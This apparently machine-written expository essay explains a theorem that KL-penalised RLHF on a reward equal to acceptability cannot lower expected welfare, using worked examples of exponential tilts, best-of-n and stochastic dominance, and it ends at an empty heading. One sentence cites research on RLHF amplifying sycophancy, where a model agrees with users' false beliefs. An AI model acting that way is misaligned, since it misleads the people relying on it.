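# When fine-tuning on a reward improves welfare: stochastic dominance, aligned rewards and fixed objectives

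## The setting and the claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to change what a language model tends to produce. Developers collect human judgments of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to make outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. Whether this makes the model better is mostly an empirical question, but the economist Joshua Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, this kind of training cannot lower expected welfare. The proof is short, but the conditions and the term "expected welfare" need a longer explanation.

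### Generator, reward model and penalty

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs z, and a user who sends the prompt receives one draw from it. A *generator* is a model viewed in this way. π(z | x) is the probability a generator gives to output z for prompt x, and π0 is the base generator, the model before RLHF.

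The base generator may be capable but not very useful, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their π0 was a version of GPT-3 that they had already trained on human-written demonstrations.

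The *reward model*, r(x, z), is a learned function that scores each output, and it is usually trained on comparisons between outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs, because in early trials people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The fitting procedure treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring output, and looks for scores that match the labelers' choices. A difference of 2 means a probability of about 88 per cent. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human demonstrations scored 0 on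 average.

In the last step the developers train the generator to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Formally, they look for the generator π that maximises

E[r(x, z)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π0).

The second term is the *KL penalty*, where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(π(z | x)/π0(z | x)) over prompts and over outputs drawn from the new generator. It is zero when the two generators agree and grows as they differ more. λ is the weight on the penalty.

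Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, equally likely under π0, with rewards 0.9 and 0.4, and let λ be 0.5. The average reward is 0.65. Shifting the odds to 80/20 in favour of the better output raises the average by 0.15, to 0.80. The divergence is 0.19, so the penalty is about 0.10, less than the gain. Putting all the probability on the better output raises the average by 0.25, to 0.90, but the divergence is 0.69 and the penalty about 0.35, which exceeds the gain. With a smaller λ the generator would move further from π0, so a small λ means strong optimisation.

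Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the generator in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. The penalty also partly defined a good output in their style tasks, where they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Acceptability and welfare

A person sends a prompt with an intention that the prompt does not fully reveal. Given that intention, an output is either acceptable or not under the standard in force where the model is deployed. Gans judges every output by its *acceptability*, q(x, z), which is the probability that it is acceptable given the prompt and the output but not the intention. For example, suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list but names no programming language. If three quarters of the people who send it will accept only Python and the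 rest will not accept Python, a correct Python function has acceptability 0.75. The standard may concern safety, quality, compliance with a policy or some mixture, because the mathematics depends only on the probability.

Operators need not value acceptability point for point, so a further function, the deployment objective V, turns it into value. With V(q) = q, the average value is simply the share of outputs that are acceptable. An operator who can use only outputs that clear a bar of 0.9 has a V that jumps from 0 to 1 at the bar. Gans offers a slightly richer case, in which a system either shows an output or discards it and generates another. Showing an acceptable output brings 1, showing an unacceptable one costs c, and discarding costs d. The system picks the better action, which gives

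V(q) = max{q(1 + c) − c, −d}.

If c is 1 and d is 0.2, the system shows anything with acceptability above 0.4. An output at 0.9 is worth 0.8, and everything below 0.4 is worth −0.2. (A better generator would presumably make a second attempt worth more. The constant d leaves that benefit out.)

*Welfare* is the average of V over prompts and outputs:

W(π) = E[V(q(x, z))], with x drawn from the distribution of prompts and z from π(· | x).

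Gans uses "fixed objectives" to mean that the function V, the standard behind q, and the mix of prompts stay the same before and after training. A hospital changes q if it tightens its rules on dosage advice after training, and it changes V if it decides that a bad answer is twice as harmful as it had thought. Nobody has to know V during training, because the reward contains only q. The comparison does require that the same V, whatever it is, apply to both generators.

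W is narrower than what economists often mean by welfare. It values outputs by one standard, and whose standard that is remains open. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and those labelers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors carries an implicit rule for aggregating preferences that society has not chosen.

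*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes this gap precisely. It treats each person's answer to each comparison as a separate source of training data and calculates how total utility across people would change if that source counted for slightly more. At the RLHF solution these effects average to zero, but each of them would be zero if the weighting of the data maximised total utility. If any are nonzero, a developer could raise total utility by reweighting the data. This is consistent with Gans's theorem, which compares the trained generator with the untrained one, not with the best one that different data could have produced.

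### Theorem 4

Let πR be the generator that solves the penalised problem. Gans's Theorem 4 assumes that r(x, z) = q(x, z) for every prompt and output and that V is nondecreasing. Then, for every λ above zero,

**W(πR) ≥ W(π0).**

If the reward is the probability that an output is acceptable, and outputs more likely to be acceptable are never worth less, then fine-tuning on the reward does not lower expected welfare, however strong the optimisation.

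Gans assumes that reward equals acceptability exactly, to separate the mechanical effect of training from the effects of a faulty reward, and drops this assumption later in the paper. The theorem also concerns the exact maximiser of the penalised objective, which a finite training run may not come near. The condition on V is milder. V can jump, stay flat or curve in either direction, as long as it never falls as acceptability rises. But value must depend only on acceptability, so two outputs with the same q count the same, even if one is three times as long or repeats what the generator gives everyone.

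The inequality is weak and gives no estimate of the gain. If every output to a given prompt is equally acceptable, training on this reward changes nothing for that prompt. Welfare also stays the same if all the outputs fall on a flat part of V, as they would in the example above if none reached 0.4.

Gans takes the theorem to explain why RLHF often works when the target is well defined and stable. The InstructGPT results fit this explanation. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. But these results do not test the theorem, because the reward was a score fitted to rankings, not a probability of acceptability.

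### A theorem about training in a paper that favours waiting

Theorem 4 goes against the main argument of the paper it comes from, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Gans. The paper is about whether preferences belong in a prediction system's training objective or in a later decision step.

Suppose, as a medical example, that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often write such a ratio into the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tried this on chest X-rays and compared it with training on an unweighted loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The unweighted model did better at every stage of training and in every run, even when judged by the 99-to-1 ratio, and they found the same on an image-classification benchmark. They argue that a loss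 function affects both how a classifier chooses given what it has learned and how much it gains from learning more, so weights that correct its choices can also weaken its learning.

Gans generalizes this. He describes a trained predictor by the spread of beliefs it produces, here the probabilities of pneumonia it assigns to different patients. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the share of patients who have the disease, whatever the training method. So two calibrated predictors for the same patients have the same average belief and can differ only in how their beliefs spread around it.

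The spread of predicted probabilities affects how good decisions are. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and a missed case carries a loss of 19 and a needless treatment a loss of 1, so that treatment is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 5 per cent. One predictor gives half the patients a probability of 2 per cent and the other half 18 per cent. A doctor using it treats only the second half, and the average loss is 0.60 per patient. Another predictor gives the two halves 6 and 14 per cent. The doctor now treats everybody and the average loss rises to 0.90, although the average prediction is still 10 per cent. Adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot undo this increase, because the second predictor's probabilities lack the information needed to separate the patients as well as the first predictor did.

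Gans's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which building preferences into training pulls beliefs towards the mean in this way. Theorem 2 shows that, in that case, a person who trains without preferences and applies them afterwards does at least as well in every decision problem about that outcome as one who builds them into training. One condition is that embedding preferences makes additional information less valuable to the training objective. For the usual weighted log loss, Gans shows that this holds for every belief only if neither weight exceeds 1. Another condition is that the beliefs learned under different objectives can be ranked by spread. Gans also assumes that the eventual user makes good use of a probability. If reading and applying a probability takes too much attention, as studies of radiologists working with AI suggest it can, a cruder predictor with the preferences built in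 may serve better.

RLHF is a form of preference embedding, since it builds a judgment about good outputs into the generator. The argument for waiting does not carry over directly, because it compares spreads around a common mean and fine-tuning changes the mean. If the rewards in the two-output example above are read as acceptabilities, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.80 once the odds are 80/20. Theorem 4 therefore uses first-order stochastic dominance, which means that one distribution gives at least as much probability as another to values above every threshold.

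The change of ordering also changes the conditions on V. The pneumonia theorems rely on a decision-maker's value being convex in beliefs, which means that spreading beliefs out never hurts on average. They do not require V to be increasing, and in the pneumonia case it is not, because a patient at 1 per cent is easier to handle well than one at 5 per cent. Theorem 4 requires only that V never falls, whether or not it is convex. When the objective itself is uncertain, the paper again favours deciding late.

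### What the premises leave open

Real reward models do not meet the first premise as stated. A score on a log-odds scale with an arbitrary zero is not a probability, and labelers can rank two answers when neither is acceptable. So it matters how closely r must match q for the conclusion to hold, and whether it is enough for r to rank outputs correctly. A harder question is what happens when the ranking is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and on one dataset labelers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

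Training may also not reach the exact optimum, πR. On a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward, their models fell well short of it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. A model that stops short of πR may or may not have moved in a harmless direction.

An operator is very unlikely to want less acceptable outputs, but standards of acceptability change, so a V that increases with acceptability under an old standard can decrease with acceptability under a new one. Even if every premise holds, Theorem 4 compares fine-tuning only with leaving the base generator π0 unchanged. An operator could also keep π0, draw several outputs and show the best, which may be the more relevant alternative.

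## How fine-tuning on a reward changes which outputs appear

Theorem 4 concerns πR, the generator that maximises average reward minus λ times the divergence from π0. Each output's probability under πR is exactly its probability under π0 multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. High-reward outputs become more common and the rest become less common.

### Solving the penalised problem

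Both parts of the objective are averages over prompts. If the generator can have any distribution at all for each prompt, the problem splits into a separate one for each. (A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may not have this freedom.) For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the task is to choose probabilities π(z) that maximise

Σ π(z) r(z) − λ Σ π(z) log(π(z)/π0(z)), subject to Σ π(z) = 1.

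In his Proposition 5, Gans solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. He adds η(Σ π(z) − 1) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(z) to zero:

r(z) − λ[log(π(z)/π0(z)) + 1] + η = 0.

Only the reward and the logarithm differ from one output to another, so log(π(z)/π0(z)) equals r(z)/λ plus a constant. Exponentiating turns the constant into a common factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes its value. With the prompt restored, the solution is

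**πR(z | x) = π0(z | x) exp(r(x, z)/λ) / Z(x),** where Z(x) = Σ π0(z | x) exp(r(x, z)/λ).

This reweighting is an *exponential tilt*. Gans assumes that reward equals acceptability, so r is q. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation for an arbitrary reward.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that the tilt is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, avoids calculus altogether. Rearranging the definitions shows that, for any generator π, the penalised objective equals

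λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ πR).

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals πR and positive otherwise, so the tilt is the only maximiser. For any other π, the size of the second term is the amount by which the objective falls short of its maximum. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the tilt puts 73 per cent of the probability on the better output and the objective reaches 0.710. The 80/20 split puts slightly too much on the better output and scores 0.704.

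The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists use it as the Boltzmann distribution, with λ as the temperature, and Dymetman notes that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered results from control theory and reinforcement learning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the formula a Bayesian reading, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/λ) in place of the likelihood. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, so developers use training algorithms that approximate πR without computing it.

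Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z(x):

πR(z)/πR(z′) = π0(z)/π0(z′) × exp((r(z) − r(z′))/λ).

The odds between two outputs therefore depend on their rewards only through the difference between them. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt multiplies both each term and Z(x) by exp(5/λ), and the factors cancel, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores does not affect the tilt. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

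### Three outputs at different strengths

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The base generator produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so mean acceptability is 0.743. Gans uses these three outputs to study a flawed reward, but here the reward is acceptability itself.

At λ = 0.2 the multipliers exp(q/λ) are about 90.0, 20.1 and 7.4. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 44.1, 9.84 and 0.148, which add up to 54.1. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.815, 0.182 and 0.003, and mean acceptability rises to 0.844. The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

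| λ | Output at 0.9 | Output at 0.6 | Output at 0.4 | Mean acceptability | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base generator | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.420 | 0.014 | 0.767 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | 0.182 | 0.003 | 0.844 | 0.229 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | below 0.001 | 0.886 | 0.521 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.696 |
| limit as λ goes to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.713 |

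The middle output becomes much rarer, although it is acceptable more often than not. An output gains probability only if its multiplier exceeds Z, that is, if its acceptability exceeds λ log Z. This break-even level rises from near the base mean of 0.743 when optimisation is weak to 0.798 at λ = 0.2, and approaches 0.9 as λ goes to zero. A rare fourth output with acceptability 0.8 would therefore become more common at first, then almost disappear as optimisation strengthens.

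*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two ends of this range, which are the base generator and pure reward maximisation over the outputs that the base generator can produce. The tilts between these ends achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. A generator with a higher mean reward than πR and no more divergence from π0 would have a higher penalised objective, which is impossible because πR maximises that objective. In the example, no generator within a divergence of 0.229 from π0 has mean acceptability above 0.844.

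An output with zero probability under π0 stays at zero, because the formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor. If a fourth output had acceptability 1 but the base generator never produced it, every row of the table would stay the same. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, but a similar limit applies to rare outputs. Since acceptability lies between 0 and 1, the tilt cannot raise or lower any output's probability by a factor of more than exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.2 this factor is 148, so an excellent answer that appears once in a million draws from π0 would appear at most 148 times in a million after training.

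### How quickly welfare rises

The table shows mean acceptability rising at every step. To see whether the same is true of other objectives, let s = 1/λ stand for the strength of optimisation and consider a small increase in s. For one prompt, with reward equal to acceptability,

log πR(z) = log π0(z) + s q(z) − log Z.

The derivative of log Z with respect to s is the mean of q under the current generator, the tilt at that value of s. Each output's probability therefore grows at a proportional rate of q(z) minus the current mean, so outputs above the mean gain and outputs below it lose. Weighting these changes by the value V(q(z)) of each output and adding them up gives

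**d/ds E[V(q)] = Cov(V(q), q),**

where the average and the covariance are both taken under the current generator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any reward and any bounded measure of behaviour. They are interested in harmful cases, where the measure is how often a model agrees with a user's false belief and its covariance with the reward may be positive.

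When reward is acceptability and V is nondecreasing, the covariance cannot be negative. Draw two outputs independently from the current generator and call their acceptabilities q and q′. The covariance is half the average of

(V(q) − V(q′)) × (q − q′).

If q is larger than q′, the second factor is positive and the first is positive or zero. If q is smaller, neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, so its average can't be negative either.

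This result is slightly stronger than Theorem 4, which compares the trained generator only with the base. Expected welfare cannot fall as optimisation gets stronger, so a developer who has trained at λ = 0.2 can go on to λ = 0.1 without reducing it. For an operator who can use only outputs with acceptability of at least 0.9, welfare in the example is the probability of the best output. It starts at 0.49 and initially rises by 0.49 × (0.9 − 0.743), or 0.077, per unit of s. It reaches 0.815 at λ = 0.2 and 0.952 at λ = 0.1.

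If V(q) = q, the covariance is the variance of q, so when optimisation is weak, the gain in mean acceptability is approximately the variance under π0 divided by λ. In the example, this variance is 0.0245. At λ = 1, the approximation gives a gain of 0.0245, and the exact gain is 0.0241. At λ = 0.2, it gives 0.122, but the exact gain is 0.101 because probability has concentrated on one output, reducing the variance to 0.014.

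The variance can also rise as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose that 1 per cent of the base generator's outputs are certain to be acceptable and the others have acceptability 0.5. The base variance is about 0.0025, so weak optimisation achieves almost nothing. At λ = 0.11, the outputs certain to be acceptable make up about half of the total, and the variance is 25 times its base value. A small gain from mild training therefore does not show that stronger training would also gain little. However, a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the total gain in mean acceptability is at most 1/(4λ).

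Training gains nothing on a prompt whose outputs are all equally acceptable, because their acceptability has zero variance. Variation between prompts does not help either. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with every output at an acceptability of 0.95, and half are hard, with every output at 0.2. Acceptability varies widely over the whole set, but training cannot replace a hard prompt with an easy one, and no prompt has a better output to favour. The rate at which welfare changes is the average of the covariances within prompts.

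Low variance also slows training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that if the reward, adjusted for the KL penalty, varies little across a model's outputs to a prompt, the training gradient for that prompt is close to zero. If good outputs to a prompt are rare, training may therefore start slowly even when the exact tilt would improve the outputs a lot.

### Other ways to favour acceptable outputs

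The multiplier is exponential because the penalty is KL(π ‖ π0). *KL divergence* is not symmetric, and a developer could penalise KL(π0 ‖ π) instead. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that the multiplier is then λ/(c − r(z)), where c is a constant larger than every reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three outputs at λ = 0.2, c is about 1.028 and the probabilities are 0.765, 0.229 and 0.006. Mean acceptability is 0.828, slightly below the 0.844 under the exponential tilt, but the multiplier still rises with acceptability. Any multiplier that does so gives first-order stochastic dominance, the property that Gans uses to prove Theorem 4.

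An operator can also favour acceptable outputs without changing the generator. The simplest way is to discard any output whose acceptability is below a threshold and draw again until one passes. This reduces the probability of every failing output to zero and multiplies that of every passing output by 1/p, where p is the chance that a single draw passes. The divergence from π0 is log(1/p). With a threshold of 0.5 in the example, the first two outputs each have probability one half and mean acceptability is 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only the best output and raises the mean to 0.9, but takes about two draws per answer. If no output passes for a prompt, the system needs some other response, such as a refusal.

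In *best-of-n*, the operator draws n outputs independently from a generator, scores them and shows the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(z) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than z, and F⁻(z) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than z only if all n draws do, which has probability F(z)ⁿ. The probability that the winner is z itself is therefore

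F(z)ⁿ − F⁻(z)ⁿ.

With n = 3 and acceptability as the score, best-of-3 selects the best of the three possible outputs if at least one draw produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.51³, or 0.867. It selects the middle output with probability 0.133, and the worst only if all three draws produce it, about 8 times in a million. Mean acceptability is 0.860. Compared with the base generator, best-of-3 multiplies the probabilities of the best, middle and worst outputs by 1.77, 0.27 and 0.0004, respectively.

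These multipliers rise with the score. Each is F(z)ⁿ − F⁻(z)ⁿ divided by the base probability F(z) − F⁻(z), which is the average slope of the curve uⁿ between F⁻(z) and F(z), and the curve gets steeper as u increases. Its slope never exceeds n, so best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely. If each output has only a small base probability, the multiplier is approximately n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the output's *rank*, meaning the share of π0's probability on outputs that score no higher.

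Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the tilt also uses the distances between them. If the middle output's acceptability rose from 0.6 to 0.89, best-of-3 would choose it exactly as often as before, but the tilt would make it almost as common as the best one. The two methods are still closely related. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that using the logarithm of an output's rank as the reward in the penalised problem gives an objective that developers use to train models to imitate best-of-n. With that reward, the tilt multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to u^(1/λ), which has the same form as the best-of-n multiplier when 1/λ = n − 1.

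Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n moves from the base generator with the formula

**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.**

The formula is exact if no single output has appreciable probability. A draw's rank is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winning ranks. Since the average of log u for the winner is −1/n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. When n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

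Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers used as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. In their example of two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-output example, best-of-3 has a true divergence of 0.322, and the formula gives 0.432. A tilt with λ at about 0.158 reaches the same mean acceptability of 0.860 at a divergence of 0.321, so best-of-3 is almost as efficient as a tilt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound by another method and shows that best-of-n improves average reward over the base generator.

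The error is small when the n draws are unlikely to repeat one another. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a base probability above δ. When a prompt asks for an essay, any particular text might have a probability below one in a million, which would put the error at n = 10 below 0.0002. The formula can be badly wrong for a yes-or-no prompt.

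## Why the shift raises every nondecreasing objective

The exponential tilt and best-of-n both multiply each output's base probability by a factor that rises with its score, which here is its acceptability. Theorem 4 uses only this fact about fine-tuning. Such reweighting never reduces the share of outputs above any given level of acceptability, so it never reduces the average of a nondecreasing V. The covariance formula for the tilt gives the same conclusion for one objective at a time. Anyone with a good measure of acceptability can compare these shares for the base and fine-tuned generators without knowing V.

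### Comparing two generators at every threshold

Draw a prompt at random, then an output from the base generator, and call the output's acceptability Q0. Let QR be the same quantity for the trained generator. QR *first-order stochastically dominates* Q0 if

P(QR ≥ t) ≥ P(Q0 ≥ t) for every threshold t.

For the prompt with three possible outputs, the tilt at λ = 0.2 changes the shares as follows:

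| Acceptability | Base generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 0.6 | 0.980 | 0.997 |
| at least 0.9 | 0.490 | 0.815 |

The shares change only at values that some output takes, so there are no other thresholds to check, and the trained generator dominates.

Statisticians had this ordering before economists did. Joag-dev, Kochar and Proschan (1995), in *A general composition theorem and its applications to certain partial orderings*, credit an early definition to Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*. Lehmann wanted to make precise the idea that large values of a parameter go with large values of the random variable it governs. The economic literature includes Quirk and Saposnik (1962), *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, and Hadar and Russell (1969), *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*. There, the outcomes are often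 sums of money, and V is the utility function of someone choosing between gambles. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea were in use by 1932, but economists and others developed it extensively only from 1969–1970.

The ordering matters for welfare because of an equivalence: QR dominates Q0 exactly when

E[V(QR)] ≥ E[V(Q0)] for every nondecreasing V.

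To get from welfare to dominance, fix a threshold t and let V be 1 at or above t and 0 below it. This V never falls, and its average is the share of outputs at or above t. If the trained generator does at least as well on every nondecreasing V, it does at least as well on each of these step functions, which is the definition of dominance. (In the terminology of *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, an ordering that one can characterise by comparing the probabilities of certain sets is a set dominance ordering. Here the sets are the outputs at or above each threshold.)

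To get from dominance to welfare, build V out of steps. Let the possible acceptabilities be q₁ < q₂ < … < qₘ. An output at q₁ is worth V(q₁), and each level qₖ that an output reaches above this adds V(qₖ) − V(qₖ₋₁). Averaging over outputs gives

E[V(Q)] = V(q₁) + Σ [V(qₖ) − V(qₖ₋₁)] × P(Q ≥ qₖ), with the sum running from k = 2 to m.

Since V is nondecreasing, every term in square brackets is nonnegative. Dominance means that each probability is at least as high for the trained generator, so the sum is too.

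A finite sum is enough for a language model with a maximum output length and a finite set of prompts. The general proof uses *quantiles*. When a generator's outputs are sorted from worst to best, a quantile is the value of the output a given fraction of the way along. One distribution dominates another exactly when its quantile at every fraction is at least as high. Since V is nondecreasing, V is then also at least as high at every fraction, and so is its average over all fractions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) states this quantile form of the definition alongside the one with thresholds. *A Note on First Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Hansen, Holt and Peled, 1978) similarly links stochastic dominance to what it calls pointwise dominance, as a basis for comparing averages of nondecreasing functions.

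The sorting pairs the worst outputs of one generator with the worst of the other, not the two answers that a particular user would have received. Many users can therefore get a worse answer from the trained generator even when dominance holds. If a user in the three-output example takes one independent draw from each generator, the trained generator's answer is better 42 per cent of the time and worse 9 per cent of the time.

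### A higher mean is not enough

Developers usually report averages, but a change that raises average acceptability can leave some operators worse off. Suppose a prompt has outputs with acceptabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A generator that produces them equally often has a mean of 0.567, and one that produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.620. Switching from the first to the second raises the share of outputs at 0.9 from 0.333 to 0.6, so an operator who needs 0.9 gains. It also lowers the share at or above 0.6 from 0.667 to 0.6, so an operator who can use anything in that range loses.

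Neither generator dominates the other, which is possible because dominance is a partial order. Chittepu and colleagues measure how far one distribution is from dominating another by adding up its shortfalls at every quantile. The second generator falls short of the first by a total of 0.027, and the first falls short of the second by 0.080. The difference, 0.053, is the rise in the mean. The mean can rise despite losses at some quantiles, but dominance allows none. For this reason, Chittepu and colleagues train models with a constraint based on dominance instead of the usual limit on expected harm.

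Dominance does imply a higher mean, or at least an equal one, because the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under its shares:

E[Q] = ∫ P(Q ≥ t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

If one distribution dominates another and their means are equal, their shares above each threshold must also be equal, so the distributions are identical. Dominance therefore cannot rank the two pneumonia predictors in the first section, which had the same average but different spreads.

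A tilt on acceptability multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises with acceptability, so it could not have produced the shift from equal thirds to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The multipliers in that shift are 1.2, 0 and 1.8, so the probability of the output with acceptability 0.2 rises while that of the output with acceptability 0.6 falls to zero.

### From rising multipliers to dominance

Gans proves this for the tilt in his Lemma 5. Take a single prompt and let w(q) be the multiplier before rescaling, which is exp(q/λ) for the tilt. The trained generator's share at or above t is the reweighted probability of those outputs divided by the total:

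P(QR ≥ t) = E[1{Q0 ≥ t} × w(Q0)] / E[w(Q0)].

The symbol 1{Q0 ≥ t} is 1 when the output clears the threshold and 0 when it does not. Both this indicator and w are nondecreasing in acceptability. *Chebyshev's covariance inequality* states that two nondecreasing functions of the same random quantity cannot have a negative covariance. The two-draw argument that showed this for V(q) and q works here as well, because whichever draw has the higher acceptability is at least as high on both functions. The average of the product is therefore at least the product of the averages:

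E[1{Q0 ≥ t} × w(Q0)] ≥ P(Q0 ≥ t) × E[w(Q0)].

Dividing both sides by E[w(Q0)] gives P(QR ≥ t) ≥ P(Q0 ≥ t), which is dominance for this prompt.

Training multiplies the share of outputs above a threshold by their average multiplier divided by the average multiplier of all outputs. In the three-output example at λ = 0.2, exp(q/λ) averages 54.1 over all outputs and is 90.0 for the best one, so the share at 0.9 grows by a factor of 1.66, from 0.490 to 0.815. Because multipliers rise with acceptability, the average multiplier of outputs above a threshold is always at least the average for all outputs.

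The proof requires only that w be nondecreasing, so it also covers best-of-n sampling with acceptability as the score and rejection of every output below a fixed acceptability threshold.

Rising multipliers guarantee what Joag-dev and colleagues call *likelihood-ratio ordering*, in which the ratio of the two distributions' densities never falls as the variable increases. They note that this condition is stronger than stochastic dominance. For example, a move from equal thirds at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 to probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4 satisfies dominance, because the share at or above 0.6 rises from 0.667 to 1 and the share at 0.9 rises from 0.333 to 0.4. But it doesn't satisfy likelihood-ratio ordering, because the multipliers are 0, 1.8 and 1.2, which fall between the middle output and the best.

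Dominance before a filter doesn't guarantee dominance after it. If a filter discards every output with acceptability below 0.6 and draws again, the remaining outputs have an average acceptability of 0.75 under the old distribution but 0.72 under the new one, because more of them are at 0.6. This cannot happen for a single prompt with a tilt on acceptability, because the multipliers of the remaining outputs still rise with acceptability, so the lemma applies to them on their own.

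### Averaging over prompts

Welfare is an average over prompts as well as outputs. The overall share of outputs at or above t is the average of the shares for individual prompts. If the mix of prompts is the same before and after training, and no prompt's share falls, the average cannot fall, so QR dominates Q0 over the whole mix. By the equivalence above, E[V(QR)] ≥ E[V(Q0)] for every nondecreasing V, which proves Theorem 4.

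The gain is strict if, for a positive share of prompts, the base generator can produce outputs that differ in V. Of two such outputs to the same prompt, the one with higher V has higher acceptability and so a larger multiplier, which makes the covariance positive.

Because dominance holds within each prompt, V can also vary from prompt to prompt. An operator might lose more from a bad answer about drug doses than from a bad limerick, and so have one V for medical prompts and another for light verse. As long as each V is nondecreasing, welfare cannot fall on either kind of prompt, in total, or for any group of users identified by the prompts they send. But the gap between groups can widen. If outputs vary in quality for English prompts but are all poor for Welsh prompts, training on acceptability improves the English answers and leaves the Welsh ones unchanged.

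The stronger ordering can fail when we average over prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and always receive an output with acceptability 0.9. The other half are hard, and the base generator gives them an output at 0.2 nine times in ten and one at 0.6 otherwise. A filter shows only outputs at or above 0.6, and the system refuses to answer when an output fails. The average acceptability of displayed outputs is 0.87. At λ of about 0.18, training makes the two outputs to a hard prompt equally likely and leaves the easy prompts unchanged. The average over all outputs rises from 0.57 to 0.65, but the average over displayed outputs falls to 0.80, because the system now answers half the hard prompts instead of a tenth, and these additional answers are acceptable less often than answers to easy prompts. An operator who sees only displayed outputs might conclude that training had made the generator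 worse.

A change in the mix of prompts can reverse the result. If users bring more difficult work to the improved model, so that 80 per cent of prompts are hard, average acceptability falls from 0.57 before training to 0.50. The generator is still better on every prompt where it has changed, but Theorem 4 does not cover changes in the mix of prompts or objectives that respond to the model in some other way.

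### Showing an output or trying again

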